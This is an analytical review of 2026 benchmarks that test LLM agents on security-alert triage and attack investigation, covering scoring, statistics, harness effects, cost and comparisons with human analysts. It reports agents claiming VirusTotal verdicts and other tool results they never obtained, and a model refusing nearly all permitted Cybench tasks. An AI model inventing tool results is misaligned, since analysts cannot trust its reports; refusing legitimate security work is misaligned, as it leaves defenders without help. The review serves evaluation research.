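In SIABench, somebody has already picked out the relevant files. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) left that selection to the agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They built their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, by replaying four days of recorded company activity through Wazuh, which collects logs and raises alerts. The agent receives one alert and can search for related alerts, look up an address or user, count events and look for unusual patterns. It then dismisses the alert or escalates it to a human analyst. According to the recordings' labels, 225 of the 1,247 alerts belonged to an attack.

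The team ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with five ways of organising the investigation. The simplest, which allowed at most three tool calls before a decision, did best but still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Its F1 score of 0.744 implies only about one false alarm, so almost all its errors were missed attacks. The other four missed between about half and 70% of the attack alerts.

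Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. When the agent used a ReAct loop, it dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong machine or hour. Alerts with little related activity may be harder to judge, so the empty searches may not have caused the whole difference. Still, no approach required the agent to check whether it had searched widely enough before closing an alert.

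Asking GPT-4.1 to review its own decisions made them less accurate overall. In one approach, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. It made most of these changes without any new evidence. In another approach, where it wrote and answered checking questions, it corrected 25 wrong decisions and changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones.

However, the sample of alerts has so little variety that it mainly tests whether an agent can recognise a web server being scanned. Two web-server rules account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and for none of the harmless ones, so a program that escalated every alert from those two rules would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents could not have known this in advance, and at another company the same rules might fire mostly on broken links.

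Missing 40% of the alerts also doesn't mean missing 40% of the attacks, because all 225 alerts come from one campaign. Directory enumeration, in which the attacker tries many web addresses to see which exist, produced 126 of them. A security team that received a few of these would probably investigate the rest. GPT-4.1 missed only 3.1% of the alerts in a more elaborate set-up, where a separate agent challenged each proposed decision, so the model's ability was not the only limit.

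*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error. Its benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios with low-level records from Windows and Linux machines, such as which program opened which file. The model receives the relevant stretch of log and has to judge an alert or find signs that the attacker set up a way to stay on the machine, moved to another machine, or stole data. The answer key gives details such as the time of each malicious action.

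The five models often reported harmless activity as an attack, although several were accurate at finding stolen data. Unusual file names and large numbers of similar events seemed to make the models more likely to report an attack. When they identified a real attack, their explanations were usually accurate.

The two benchmarks give models different information to start with, which may explain why one found too little suspicion and the other too much. AuditBench gives the model the log lines, and three of its four tasks ask it to look for a particular kind of attack. In ALERT-BENCH, an agent whose searches fail has only the original alert. The studies also used different models and logs, so this explanation is uncertain. Neither error rate is likely to apply to a security team's agent if it works differently.

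### Three leads, two of them irrelevant

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents less starting information and a more demanding task. It covers advanced persistent threats, which are capable attackers who stay in a network for a long time. The team reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and generated 16.4 million log records, of which fewer than 0.07% belong to the attacks. An agent receives three leads, only one of which comes from the attack. It then searches the logs and writes a report that cites specific records for each of the attacker's actions.

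One reconstruction concerns a group called APT27. An agent started with a web request and traced the visitor's address to a second request for a file called `error2.aspx`. It then found that the web server's own program had created the file, and followed the programs that started afterwards to one that connected to an outside server.

The scorer checks whether the records are enough to establish each action. A record of a new file may identify the program that created it only by a number, so the agent also needs the record that links that number to the program's name. Most of the actions (70.1%) require at least two records. For 63.4%, more than one set of records is enough, and the scorer accepts any of them.

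The team applies this check to the available logs, the agent's search results, and its report. For example, if an attacker carried out 20 actions, the logs might contain enough evidence for 18 of them, the agent's searches might return enough for 9, and its report might cite enough for 5.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available in the logs | 18 / 20 | 90% |
| Available evidence that the agent acquired | 9 / 18 | 50% |
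| Available evidence that the report cited | 5 / 18 | 28% |
| Acquired evidence that the report cited | 5 / 9 | 56% |

Eleven models investigated ten of the reconstructions. On average, they obtained sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, but cited sufficient evidence in their reports for 25.0%, a little over half as many.

The gap is real, but the scoring probably exaggerates it. An action counts as acquired if the search results included the necessary records, even if the agent saw only a preview and never opened them. The citation measure is much stricter, because it ignores records that the report cites only under hypotheses or uncertainties. An agent may therefore have "acquired" evidence without recognising what it was. In other cases the report may describe the action correctly but omit the record that links a number to a program. An analyst could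 sometimes find that record with one more query, but having to do this for most findings would leave little time saved by using the agent.

Results also differed widely between models, which the average does not show. With all the logs available, searching only for the three leads returned sufficient evidence for 16.4% of the actions, while MiniMax-M3 reached 59.0% and GPT-6-Astra 80.3%. These percentages are consistent with 10, 36 and 49 of 61 actions. The sample is small, but a gain from 10 to 49 is too large to be chance, and it shows that a strong recent model can find sufficient evidence for far more actions than a search for its leads alone.

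Companies keep different logs, so the team also tested the agents with some logs missing. The full benchmark has 370 cases, made by applying seven conditions to each of the 56 attacks where possible. The table shows how many actions the remaining logs could still establish in the ten reconstructions.

| Condition | Actions the logs can establish |
|---|---|
| All logs | 97.3% |
| Only records from the computers themselves | 85.3% |
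| Only network records | 37.3% |
| Older records deleted | 65.3% |
| A sample of the records | 94.7% |
| Evidence of one action deliberately removed | 85.3% |
| The same number of harmless records removed | 97.3% |

A company that keeps only network logs could not establish most of these actions with any agent. Missing logs also changed what the agents reported about actions that could still be established. When the agents had only the computers' own records, the share of such actions with sufficient citations fell slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%, but which actions had them changed a lot. Out of every 1,000 such actions, about 275 had sufficient citations at first. Of these, 98 no longer did, while 82 others now did.

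In the APT27 case, for example, one agent found the creator of `error2.aspx` when it had all the logs. Without the network records, it searched for a web log that no longer existed and never found the creator, although the records that identified the creator were still there.

Wang, Li and colleagues take the turnover as a sign that agents adapt poorly to different logs. Some of it may be chance, since an agent that repeats the same investigation can take a different route and cite different records. Each result is also based on few actions. GPT-5.6-Luna's coverage rose from 24.4% to 43.9% without the network logs, which fits a change from 10 to 18 actions out of 41.

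For 72.7% of the actions that lost their citations under that condition, the search results did not contain enough evidence. For the other 27.3%, the evidence was in the results but the agent left it out of the report, which a better search tool would not fix. Such omissions made up 55.6% of the losses when older records were missing.

### When the evidence is already on the table

An agent also has to understand the records it finds. In *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this separately by giving the model all the relevant evidence, already sorted and linked. They ran 29 kinds of attack on test systems and cut the logs into short extracts. For 216 of these, a model had to decide whether the attack was still in preparation, was being carried out or had produced a result, or whether there was too little evidence to tell.

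For example, a web server's log may show a request containing the command `cat /etc/passwd`, which prints a list of user accounts, and a success code in reply. That proves only that the request arrived and the server answered. If another log shows that the command ran, and the network traffic contains lines from the list, the attacker got the data.

The best of eight models classified 96 of 216 extracts (44.44%) correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Correct answers sometimes came with faulty reasoning, so even this figure may overstate the models' understanding. But the category boundaries are a matter of definition, and a model that places a borderline case one stage too early may still understand the attack fairly well.

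This is relevant to the missing citations in APTInvestBench. An agent that cannot tell an attempted command from a successful one has no good way to decide which records its report needs. If it searched better, it would list more records, but its account of the attack would be no more reliable.

### Almost no lead

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), the hardest of these tests, gives the agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and requires it to submit the exact timestamps of the malicious events. The attacks come from a public library of recordings and cover 106 procedures. Software combines the recordings into campaigns, shifts the times and disguises the names, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memory. The ground truth comes from Sigma rules.

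Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models and found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No model found all the events in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every ATT&CK tactic. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not reach it for any.

Kumar is the chief executive of Simbian, a company that sells security agents. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports that Simbian also announced results for a larger group of 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 was again the best. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that it found 4.49% of the events and had a coverage score of 0.46. Simbian describes this score as the average share of attack evidence that the model found for each tactic.

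These two numbers can both be right if some actions leave far more events than others. Suppose an attack has five actions, each serving a different tactic. Four leave 5 events each, and the fifth, which encrypts files, leaves 980. An agent that finds every event of the first four and none of the fifth has found 20 of 1,000 events, or 2%. It has also found all the evidence for four of the five tactics, so the average share it found per tactic is 80%. A human investigator would rarely list all 980 events, because one of them is enough to start restoring the files.

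The answer key may lower the scores too, because Sigma rules match only part of what an attacker leaves behind. For instance, a rule may match the launch of the `at` command but not the scheduled program that runs later. An agent that flagged the later event would get no credit, although it had found real evidence. A broad rule may also put harmless events in the key, depending on how the team applied the rules.

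So the 3.8% is low largely because the task requires agents to list almost every event in an answer key that is itself incomplete. It does not mean that the agents overlooked 96% of what the attackers did. The coverage score of 0.46 is probably a better guide to what a defender would learn, and it is still poor. GPT-5 scored only 0.17, and every model effectively missed whole categories of attack.

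Some failures clearly came from the agents. They had 50 queries per campaign, but Black Hat MEA reports that some stopped early because they believed they had finished. Agents in ALERT-BENCH similarly dismissed alerts when they ended an investigation too soon after an unsuccessful search. These models were bad at judging when a search was complete, which they had to do because they had no list of what to find.

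The results also come from a simple ReAct loop, and Simbian argues that models need a more sophisticated harness. It says it has reached 95% accuracy for its customers with some of the techniques it recommends. That figure helps sell Simbian's product, and it cannot be compared with the benchmark's results because it comes from different work.

These scores date from April 2026, and defenders in late 2026 have much stronger models. GPT-6-Astra's performance on APTInvestBench suggests that a rerun would produce better results, but the agents in that benchmark had a genuine lead and did not have to list every event. With the same scoring, even a much better investigator might still find well under 50% of the events.

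### Why the results are so far apart

*DiagChain* (2026), another benchmark for reconstructing attacks, attributes success on such tests to the length of the investigation, the amount of data, the way the data reaches the model and the budget. The amount of data seems to matter less than one might expect. Wang, Li and colleagues count 923,200 rows in ExCyTIn-Bench's eight incidents, an average of about 115,000 per incident. The Cyber Defense Benchmark's range includes that average, but scores on it are far lower. APTInvestBench has about 290,000 records per attack, and agents still found a good part of the evidence.

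Allowing an agent more queries helps, but with diminishing returns. On ExCyTIn-Bench, o4-mini scored about 0.07 with 5 steps and 0.37 with 25, though across models most of the gain came in the first 15 steps. An agent on the Cyber Defense Benchmark had twice as many queries but had to find every event of a campaign instead of one answer.

The larger differences are in what the agent knows at the start and what the scorer accepts at the end.

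| Benchmark | Starting point | What earns credit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A question that describes a related alert | The right answer, or a finding on the way to it | 0.606 |
| ALERT-BENCH | One alert | The right decision | 60% of attack alerts caught, or 97% with the special set-up |
| APTInvestBench | Three leads, one of them genuine | Any sufficient set of records for an action | Evidence acquired for 80% of actions, with all logs |
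| Cyber Defense Benchmark | At most a general briefing | The timestamp of each event in the key | 3.8% of events |

An agent given a good hint, such as the user, the file and the approximate time, can search for these directly and tell when it has found the answer. That may also be why most models did well on GreyNoise's task of tracing an alert back to its cause. The Cyber Defense Benchmark offers neither advantage. Its paper describes the task as free of hints, while Black Hat MEA mentions a threat briefing, but even with a briefing the agent did not know how many events to look for.

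These benchmarks cannot show how much any single factor contributes, because they also differ in models, logs and tools. A fairer comparison would keep the attack and logs the same, and give the same model first a question, then an alert, then neither. It would also score each report by both events and actions.

Other security work shows the same contrast between knowing about attacks and dealing with them. In *CAIBench* (2025), a collection of tests that includes attack and defence contests, models scored about 70% on knowledge questions and 20% to 40% in multi-step scenarios. The two kinds of task use different scales, so the size of that gap has no exact meaning. Scores on investigations have risen since then, with Opus 4.5 scoring twice as high as GPT-4o on ExCyTIn-Bench. But CAIBench would have to be run again on both kinds of task to show whether its gap has narrowed.

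## How much of a score is the model, and how much is the set-up or chance?

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.637 on CTI-REALM in March, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.624. Each score is an average over 50 tasks, and another 50 tasks of the same kind would have given somewhat different averages. The standard error estimates the size of this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. Chakraborty and colleagues report standard errors of 0.037 for Opus 4.6 and 0.034 for Opus 4.5.

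Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to compare two such scores. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.037² + 0.034²) ≈ 0.050

The two models' scores differ by 0.013, about a quarter of a standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.09 to +0.11, so either model could be clearly better.

### How many tasks would be enough?

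Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of tasks each model needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ² + σ²) / 0.05²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The standard deviation of task scores, σ, is about 0.264 for Opus 4.6 (0.0374 × √50). If the other model's scores vary as much, n is about 440, nearly nine times the size of the benchmark.

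The number falls if both models attempt the same tasks and the team compares them task by task, because a task that is hard for both lowers both scores and barely affects the difference. How much this helps depends on how closely the two models' task scores correlate, which Chakraborty and colleagues do not report.

| Correlation of task scores | Tasks needed to detect 0.05 | Smallest difference that 50 tasks can reliably detect |
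|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 220 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 0.07 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 would leave the two Opus models less than one standard error apart.

Running the same tasks again is a weaker remedy. It averages out the luck in each attempt, but the tasks remain the same small sample, so Miller warns against treating every attempt as an independent observation. The published intervals for the three repeated runs on 25 tasks appear to be calculated as if all 75 attempts were independent. For Opus 4.6, the interval of 0.553 to 0.673 matches one calculated by dividing the standard deviation of 0.263 by √75. Chakraborty and colleagues write that most of the variation comes from differences in task difficulty. If all of it did, the correct divisor would be √25 and the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide.

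A score is less precise when the questions are related. In one of Miller's examples, accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error. CyberSOCEval has 588 questions about only 45 reports. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points if the questions were independent, and over 7 if each report were effectively one question. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two.

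Comparing many models adds another source of error. The 16 configurations in the March table form 120 pairs. If all 16 were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still find about six pairs significantly different on average. Chakraborty and colleagues found 71 significant differences, but only 34 remained after they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With the correction, a pair has to differ by about 3.5 standard errors instead of 2, or roughly 0.15 points instead of 0.09 if the scores are independent.

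The paper does not name its test, but treating the scores as independent gives similar counts, about 60 and 30. Each of those 30 pairs includes at least one of the five lowest-scoring configurations. The table therefore separates strong configurations from weak ones but does not establish the order at the top. The correction is strict, and failing it does not show that two models are equal. A single planned comparison of Opus 4.6 with GPT-5 at medium effort would not need the correction, but that gap is only 1.3 standard errors. Fugu-Cyber's later lead of 0.048 over GPT-5.5 would be about one standard error if its scores varied as much.

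### The same model in a different harness

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies the prompt, tools, memory and limits. The clearest measurements come from programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times on 500 software repairs, in two harnesses and at two randomness settings. With nothing changed between runs, a model's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Scores still varied when the randomness setting was zero.

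Changing the harness affected Devstral-2's score far more than DeepSWE-preview's. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness and 34.9% in one called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in the minimal harness and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's lead was therefore 32 points in the first harness and half a point in the second.

The harness does not always have such a large effect. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how agents organise scattered information, no harness moved the average score by more than 0.7 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports effects for particular pairings of model and harness, but no harness was consistently ahead. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of models were across harnesses, with values from 0.15 on one benchmark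 to 0.85 on another. It recommends using several harnesses when the aim is to judge the models themselves.

The harness also affects scores on the security benchmarks. GPT-4.1 missed far fewer alerts on ALERT-BENCH when a second agent challenged its decisions, and written advice raised GPT-5-Mini's score on CTI-REALM. CTI-REALM's main results come from a single harness, so they show how models rank in that harness.

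### Do rankings change when cost counts?

A model that searches longer may find more, but the search also costs more. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured what agents achieve for the money spent on them in attack and defence. The attack tasks were the 39 hacking challenges in Cybench, in which the agent must find a hidden string. The defence tasks were 31 questions from Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a public investigation contest by the security company Splunk. The agents used the same kind of ReAct loop for both, with different tools.

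The team added up the price of the model's tokens and, for BOTS, the price of outside lookups. A web search cost half a cent, and a purchased record of a domain's past owners cost $1.29. Searches of Splunk's logs counted as free. The totals leave out servers, storage and the analyst's time to review the answers, which could easily cost more than the model. Each agent attempted every task three times and could spend up to $2.10 per attempt.

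| Model | Cybench solved | Cost per solve | BOTS points | Cost per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | $1.31 | 83.7% | $3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | $1.43 | 92.1% | $3.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $0.42 | 91.4% | $4.70 |

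Cost changes the middle of the rankings more than the top. Opus 4.8 was both the best and the cheapest on BOTS. When the six models are ranked by cost, Luna moves from fourth to second and GPT-5.5 falls behind DeepSeek v4 Flash. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks, and only Sol had a lower cost per solve. Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts, so its low figure comes from a few cheap successes and is weak evidence of what solving the whole set would cost. The rankings change more between attack and defence, with GPT-5.5 well ahead of Opus 4.8 in attack but well behind it in defence.

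The figures for cost per success are probably about three times too high. Opus 4.8's Cybench run cost $94.58, but one attempt at each of the 39 challenges would cost at most $81.90, since each attempt is capped at $2.10. The total must therefore cover more than one attempt per challenge, presumably all three, while the number of solved challenges is an average over the three. GPT-5.5's cost per successful attempt would then be about $0.39. The error affects every model equally, so it doesn't change the rankings.

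Kassianik and colleagues also replayed the finished runs with a limit of $0.80 per attempt. The share of Cybench challenges that Opus 4.8 solved would have fallen by 19 percentage points, but its BOTS score would have fallen by only 3. The agents had no information about their budgets, though, and might have worked differently with it.

The team concludes that extra spending brings smaller gains in defence, partly because doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit to $4.20 raised its BOTS score by only 0.9 points. But the run with the higher limit cost less in total, $39.29 against $43.50, so this comparison did not test higher spending. A 250-message limit stopped the agent in 14 of 93 attempts and may have restricted it more than the spending limit did.

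Models may look efficient at investigating BOTS partly because they remember the contest's answers, which have been public for years. Given only the questions, with no logs or tools, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. Claude Fable 5 used fewer tool calls than any other model, but its efficiency depended less on memory, since it earned 14.6% without tools and 88.4% with them.

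A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. After OpenAI verified Kassianik and colleagues' account, Sol's score on Cybench rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. On BOTS, the scores of all three GPT-5.6 models fell by 12 to 14 points, although none had refused anything there before. The researchers do not claim that verification caused the drop, because the provider may have changed other things between the runs.

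### Lookups that never happened

An agent can also cost less to run because it skips work. Elastic, which sells security software and the platform its test runs on, found that some models reported a verdict from VirusTotal, the database of malicious files, without consulting it. An analyst who reads only the final answer cannot tell a made-up verdict from a real one.

Elastic staged an intrusion and gave every model the same agent, data and 21 requests, such as assessing an alert or opening a case. It recorded every tool call with its parameters and result. A judge then graded the records without knowing which model had produced them.

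A script can check an agent's claim about a hash or a count against the record of its tool calls. In an example Elastic prints, the agent reported that 65 engines had flagged a file, and its VirusTotal call had returned 65 malicious verdicts. The claim would fail if the record contained no such call, or if the call had returned an error or concerned another file. If the agent summarizes hundreds of log rows, a person or a model judge has to decide whether the rows support the summary. For actions, the grader can inspect the system itself. Elastic tests the automated workflows that models write by running them.

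A correct answer doesn't prove that a model looked anything up, especially in Elastic's test. The "malicious" file in that test has the hash of EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design. The hash appears all over the internet, so a model may remember it. Elastic caps unsupported answers at 6 out of 10, but its results page advises against a model only if it scores 5 or below, so a model that looked nothing up could in principle still pass.

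Elastic does not say how often models invented results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined the wrong answers of 13 mostly older models and found invented tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. The harness was partly responsible. When proprietary models answered wrongly without a tool result, they had nearly always written a tool request and a final answer in the same message, and the harness accepted the answer before running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in that harness and in 93.5% with a standard tool interface.

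CTI-REALM may have a similar problem. The agent has to paste the rows its query returned into its answer, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not make clear whether the scorer reruns the query. If it does not, an agent could earn points for rows it made up.

Elastic's scores are also less precise than their two decimal places imply. Elastic describes 21 requests to more than two dozen models as "more than 500" conversations, which implies one attempt per request and three requests per skill. Many models get 9 out of 10 on most skills, so the test hardly separates them. Some overall scores depend on a single zero. Claude Fable 5.1 has a joint-best 9.1 for agent work but 5.53 overall, because it scored 0 for grouping alerts into attacks. Elastic grades that task from 1 to 10, so the zero probably means that the model gave no usable answer. Under Elastic's stated method, such failures should be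 counted separately from quality.

### Choosing among 66 settings

David Bianco, who devised the pyramid of indicators, now works at Cisco Talos, the research group of a company that sells security products. In *Choose your fighter*, Bianco (2026) describes a test of 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Each model examined about 80,000 log records and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be synthetic. The records were synthetic, so a higher score was better. Four prompts cast the model as different kinds of analyst, such as a threat hunter, and the team planned five rounds for each combination.

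Higher effort settings tended to cost more but did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 96.25 at its highest setting, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell with every increase. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points from medium to high effort and lost 9.5 at the next level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the required answer format in 15 of 29 attempts at maximum effort. For the same model, effort and round, the threat-hunter prompt typically led to scores five points higher than the detection-engineer prompt.

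The task included no real dataset for comparison, so a model that called everything synthetic would score 100. A high score may therefore reflect a tendency to call data synthetic rather than skill at telling the difference, and the threat-hunter prompt may just encourage that tendency. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also ran in their own companies' harnesses. For these reasons, the scores are a poor guide to which model to buy.

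The method of choosing is more useful. Bianco records quality, cost, time and consistency, which he measures as the gap between a setting's median and lowest scores. He then looks for the Pareto frontier, the options that no other option beats on one measure while matching it on the rest. Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench results show how this works with two measures, the share solved and the total cost. Leaving out the models that refused nearly everything, three options remain:

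| Option | Solved | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $42.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | $40.66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, limited to $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 |

Opus 4.8 is not on the frontier because GPT-5.5 solved more at a lower cost. Few buyers would give up 15 points to save $2 with Luna, but the frontier doesn't show whether a saving is worth the lower score. It also doesn't account for chance, so one unlucky run can remove an option.

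### What a score report must state

The UK government's test collection gives each benchmark a version, such as 4-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, if the number differs, readers should check whether the scores are still comparable. The version alone is not enough to compare two scores, and a reader needs at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
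| Task version | The version, the task set and the number of tasks |
| Harness | The prompt, tools, memory and agent loop, with their versions |
| Budget | Limits on messages, tokens, time and money, what the agent actually used, and whether it knew the limits |
| Judge | The model and instructions, and how well its marks agree with people's |
| Runs | How many per task, and whether the standard error treats repeated or related tasks as independent |
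| Refusals and failures | How many there were, how they were scored, and what access the account had |

Chakraborty and colleagues report most of this for the top result in the March table, including an average of about 472,000 tokens per task. They do not report the number of refusals or unreadable answers, so a reader cannot tell how many points were lost to those rather than to bad detections.

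## Do benchmark scores predict help to working analysts?

*How AI Agents Are Turning Threat Intelligence Into Validated Detections* (adityakumar60, 2026) appeared on a Microsoft blog a month after the company announced CTI-REALM. Drawing on the benchmark's scores, it contrasts "hours to days" of manual work per threat report with a process that takes minutes plus human validation. CTI-REALM did not time any analysts, so although agents may well save detection engineers time, these scores cannot show how much.

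To infer a practical benefit from a benchmark score, researchers would need to know how well working analysts do on the same tasks. They would also need logs with as much harmless activity as a real organisation produces, and measurements of how quickly and accurately people work when they use the agent in their jobs. All three kinds of evidence exist in some form, but hardly ever for the same tasks.

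### How well do analysts do?

A score of 0.637 on CTI-REALM is hard to interpret without knowing what a detection engineer would score under the same conditions. Only 12% of the papers in the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) compare an agent with people. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), three analysts judged whether the models' answers were acceptable, which doesn't show how well the analysts would have answered themselves. Bertiger and colleagues compared generated rules with human-written ones, but the people who wrote them had seen many more examples than the model had.

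A better human baseline comes from a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles alerts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC, with more than 30,000 logged events in total. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but could not use AI. They had to decide whether each case was a real security problem and explain why.

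The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72 (83%). Four of the six cases were false alarms, so somebody who always answered "false alarm" would have scored 67%. Only 22 of the 72 answers (31%) combined a correct decision with a correct explanation. In one case, developers had set off alarms with traffic that a firewall rule was written to allow. Eleven analysts recognised the false alarm, but only one explained it correctly.

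Even this answer key has a doubtful entry. The results treat a Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have made the check. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls to 75%.

These results show that a low score on some investigation benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is worse than an analyst. APTInvestBench requires agents to cite sufficient records for every action, and experienced people with five minutes per case often can't justify even a correct decision. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, though.

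### One attack in a million

Suppose a detection rule catches 95% of attack events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a company's logs, one event in a million belongs to an attack. The share of alarms that are real is the rule's precision:

precision = (0.95 × 0.000001) / (0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.00095

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. The same rule would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of attack events and harmless ones:

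| | Test sample | One day of live logs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack events | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 1,000 | 9,999,990 |
| Attack events caught | 950 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 1 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.00095 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.002 |

The rule makes errors at the same rate in both columns. Precision falls because the live logs contain a million harmless events for every attack event, and F1 falls with it. For half the alarms to be real, the rule could flag only about one harmless event in a million.

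Small tests cannot confirm such a low rate. If a rule raises no alarms on n independent harmless events, the upper 95% confidence limit for its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. A rule with no false alarms on 100,000 harmless events could therefore still have a rate of 3 in 100,000, or about 30 false alarms for every attack event in the live logs. A tester would need about three million harmless events without an alarm to lower the limit to one in a million.

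False alarms often share a cause. If one backup job causes 9,000 of 10,000 false alarms, an analyst can exclude it with a single line. But somebody has to find the backup job first, and an attacker may be able to use the exclusion to avoid detection.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The centre's nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of these were linked to successful attacks. This rate is much higher than one in a million because detection rules had already filtered the events.

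At that rate, even the agent with the best result on ALERT-BENCH would escalate mostly harmless alerts. Tsegai and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.958 for the set-up where a separate agent challenges each decision. Their figures imply that it escalated 218 of 225 attack alerts and 12 of 1,022 harmless ones, in a sample where 18% of alerts came from attacks. With the same error rates and 100,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from attacks, it would escalate nearly all 10 along with about 1,170 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 0.95 to 0.008.

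The agent would still have removed almost 99% of the queue. But at ten minutes per alert, an estimate used in SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), the remaining alerts would take about 25 analysts a full working day.

### What counts as a false alarm?

Analysts have complained about false alarms for years. In a survey by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (*99% False Positives*, 2022), 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produced false alarms. The team then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, who distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", where the rule correctly finds what it was written to find, such as an outdated version of Java, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. In Yang and colleagues' data, 49% of alerts were benign triggers and at least another 27% were attacks that had failed.

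Newer figures on workload come mostly from companies that sell products to reduce it. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a survey sponsored by Crogl, which found an average of 4,330 alerts a day for seven staff, who investigated 37% of them. Each person therefore investigated about 230 alerts a day, or one every two minutes, so many of these investigations must be very brief. The SANS paper, sponsored by TandemTrace, says nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

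Benign triggers are difficult to reproduce in a benchmark because whether an alert is harmless depends on the organisation. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) say a realistic dataset would need alerts from many sources, analysts' decisions, records of their investigations, information about the organisation and at least six months of data. The largest public collection in their survey, Microsoft's GUIDE, has 1.6 million alerts but meets only the first two requirements.

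### Analysts with and without AI

Some studies measure the benefit to analysts directly. Microsoft ran several early ones on an assistant it sells. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave half of their outside participants the assistant and set everyone four tasks, such as summarising an incident. Participants new to the profession were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a trial with 147 security professionals.

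*From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the economics of adopting language models, notes that experts were about 26% slower on a response task with AI assistance. It also cites observational data from live operations, where AI assistance was associated with a drop of about 30% in the average time to resolve an incident. The teams with the assistant may have differed in other ways.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft tested a more specialised product, an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The study randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups. One group worked without the agent, one saw its verdicts and reasons, and one received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had ordered them. Each analyst classified 25 real emails.

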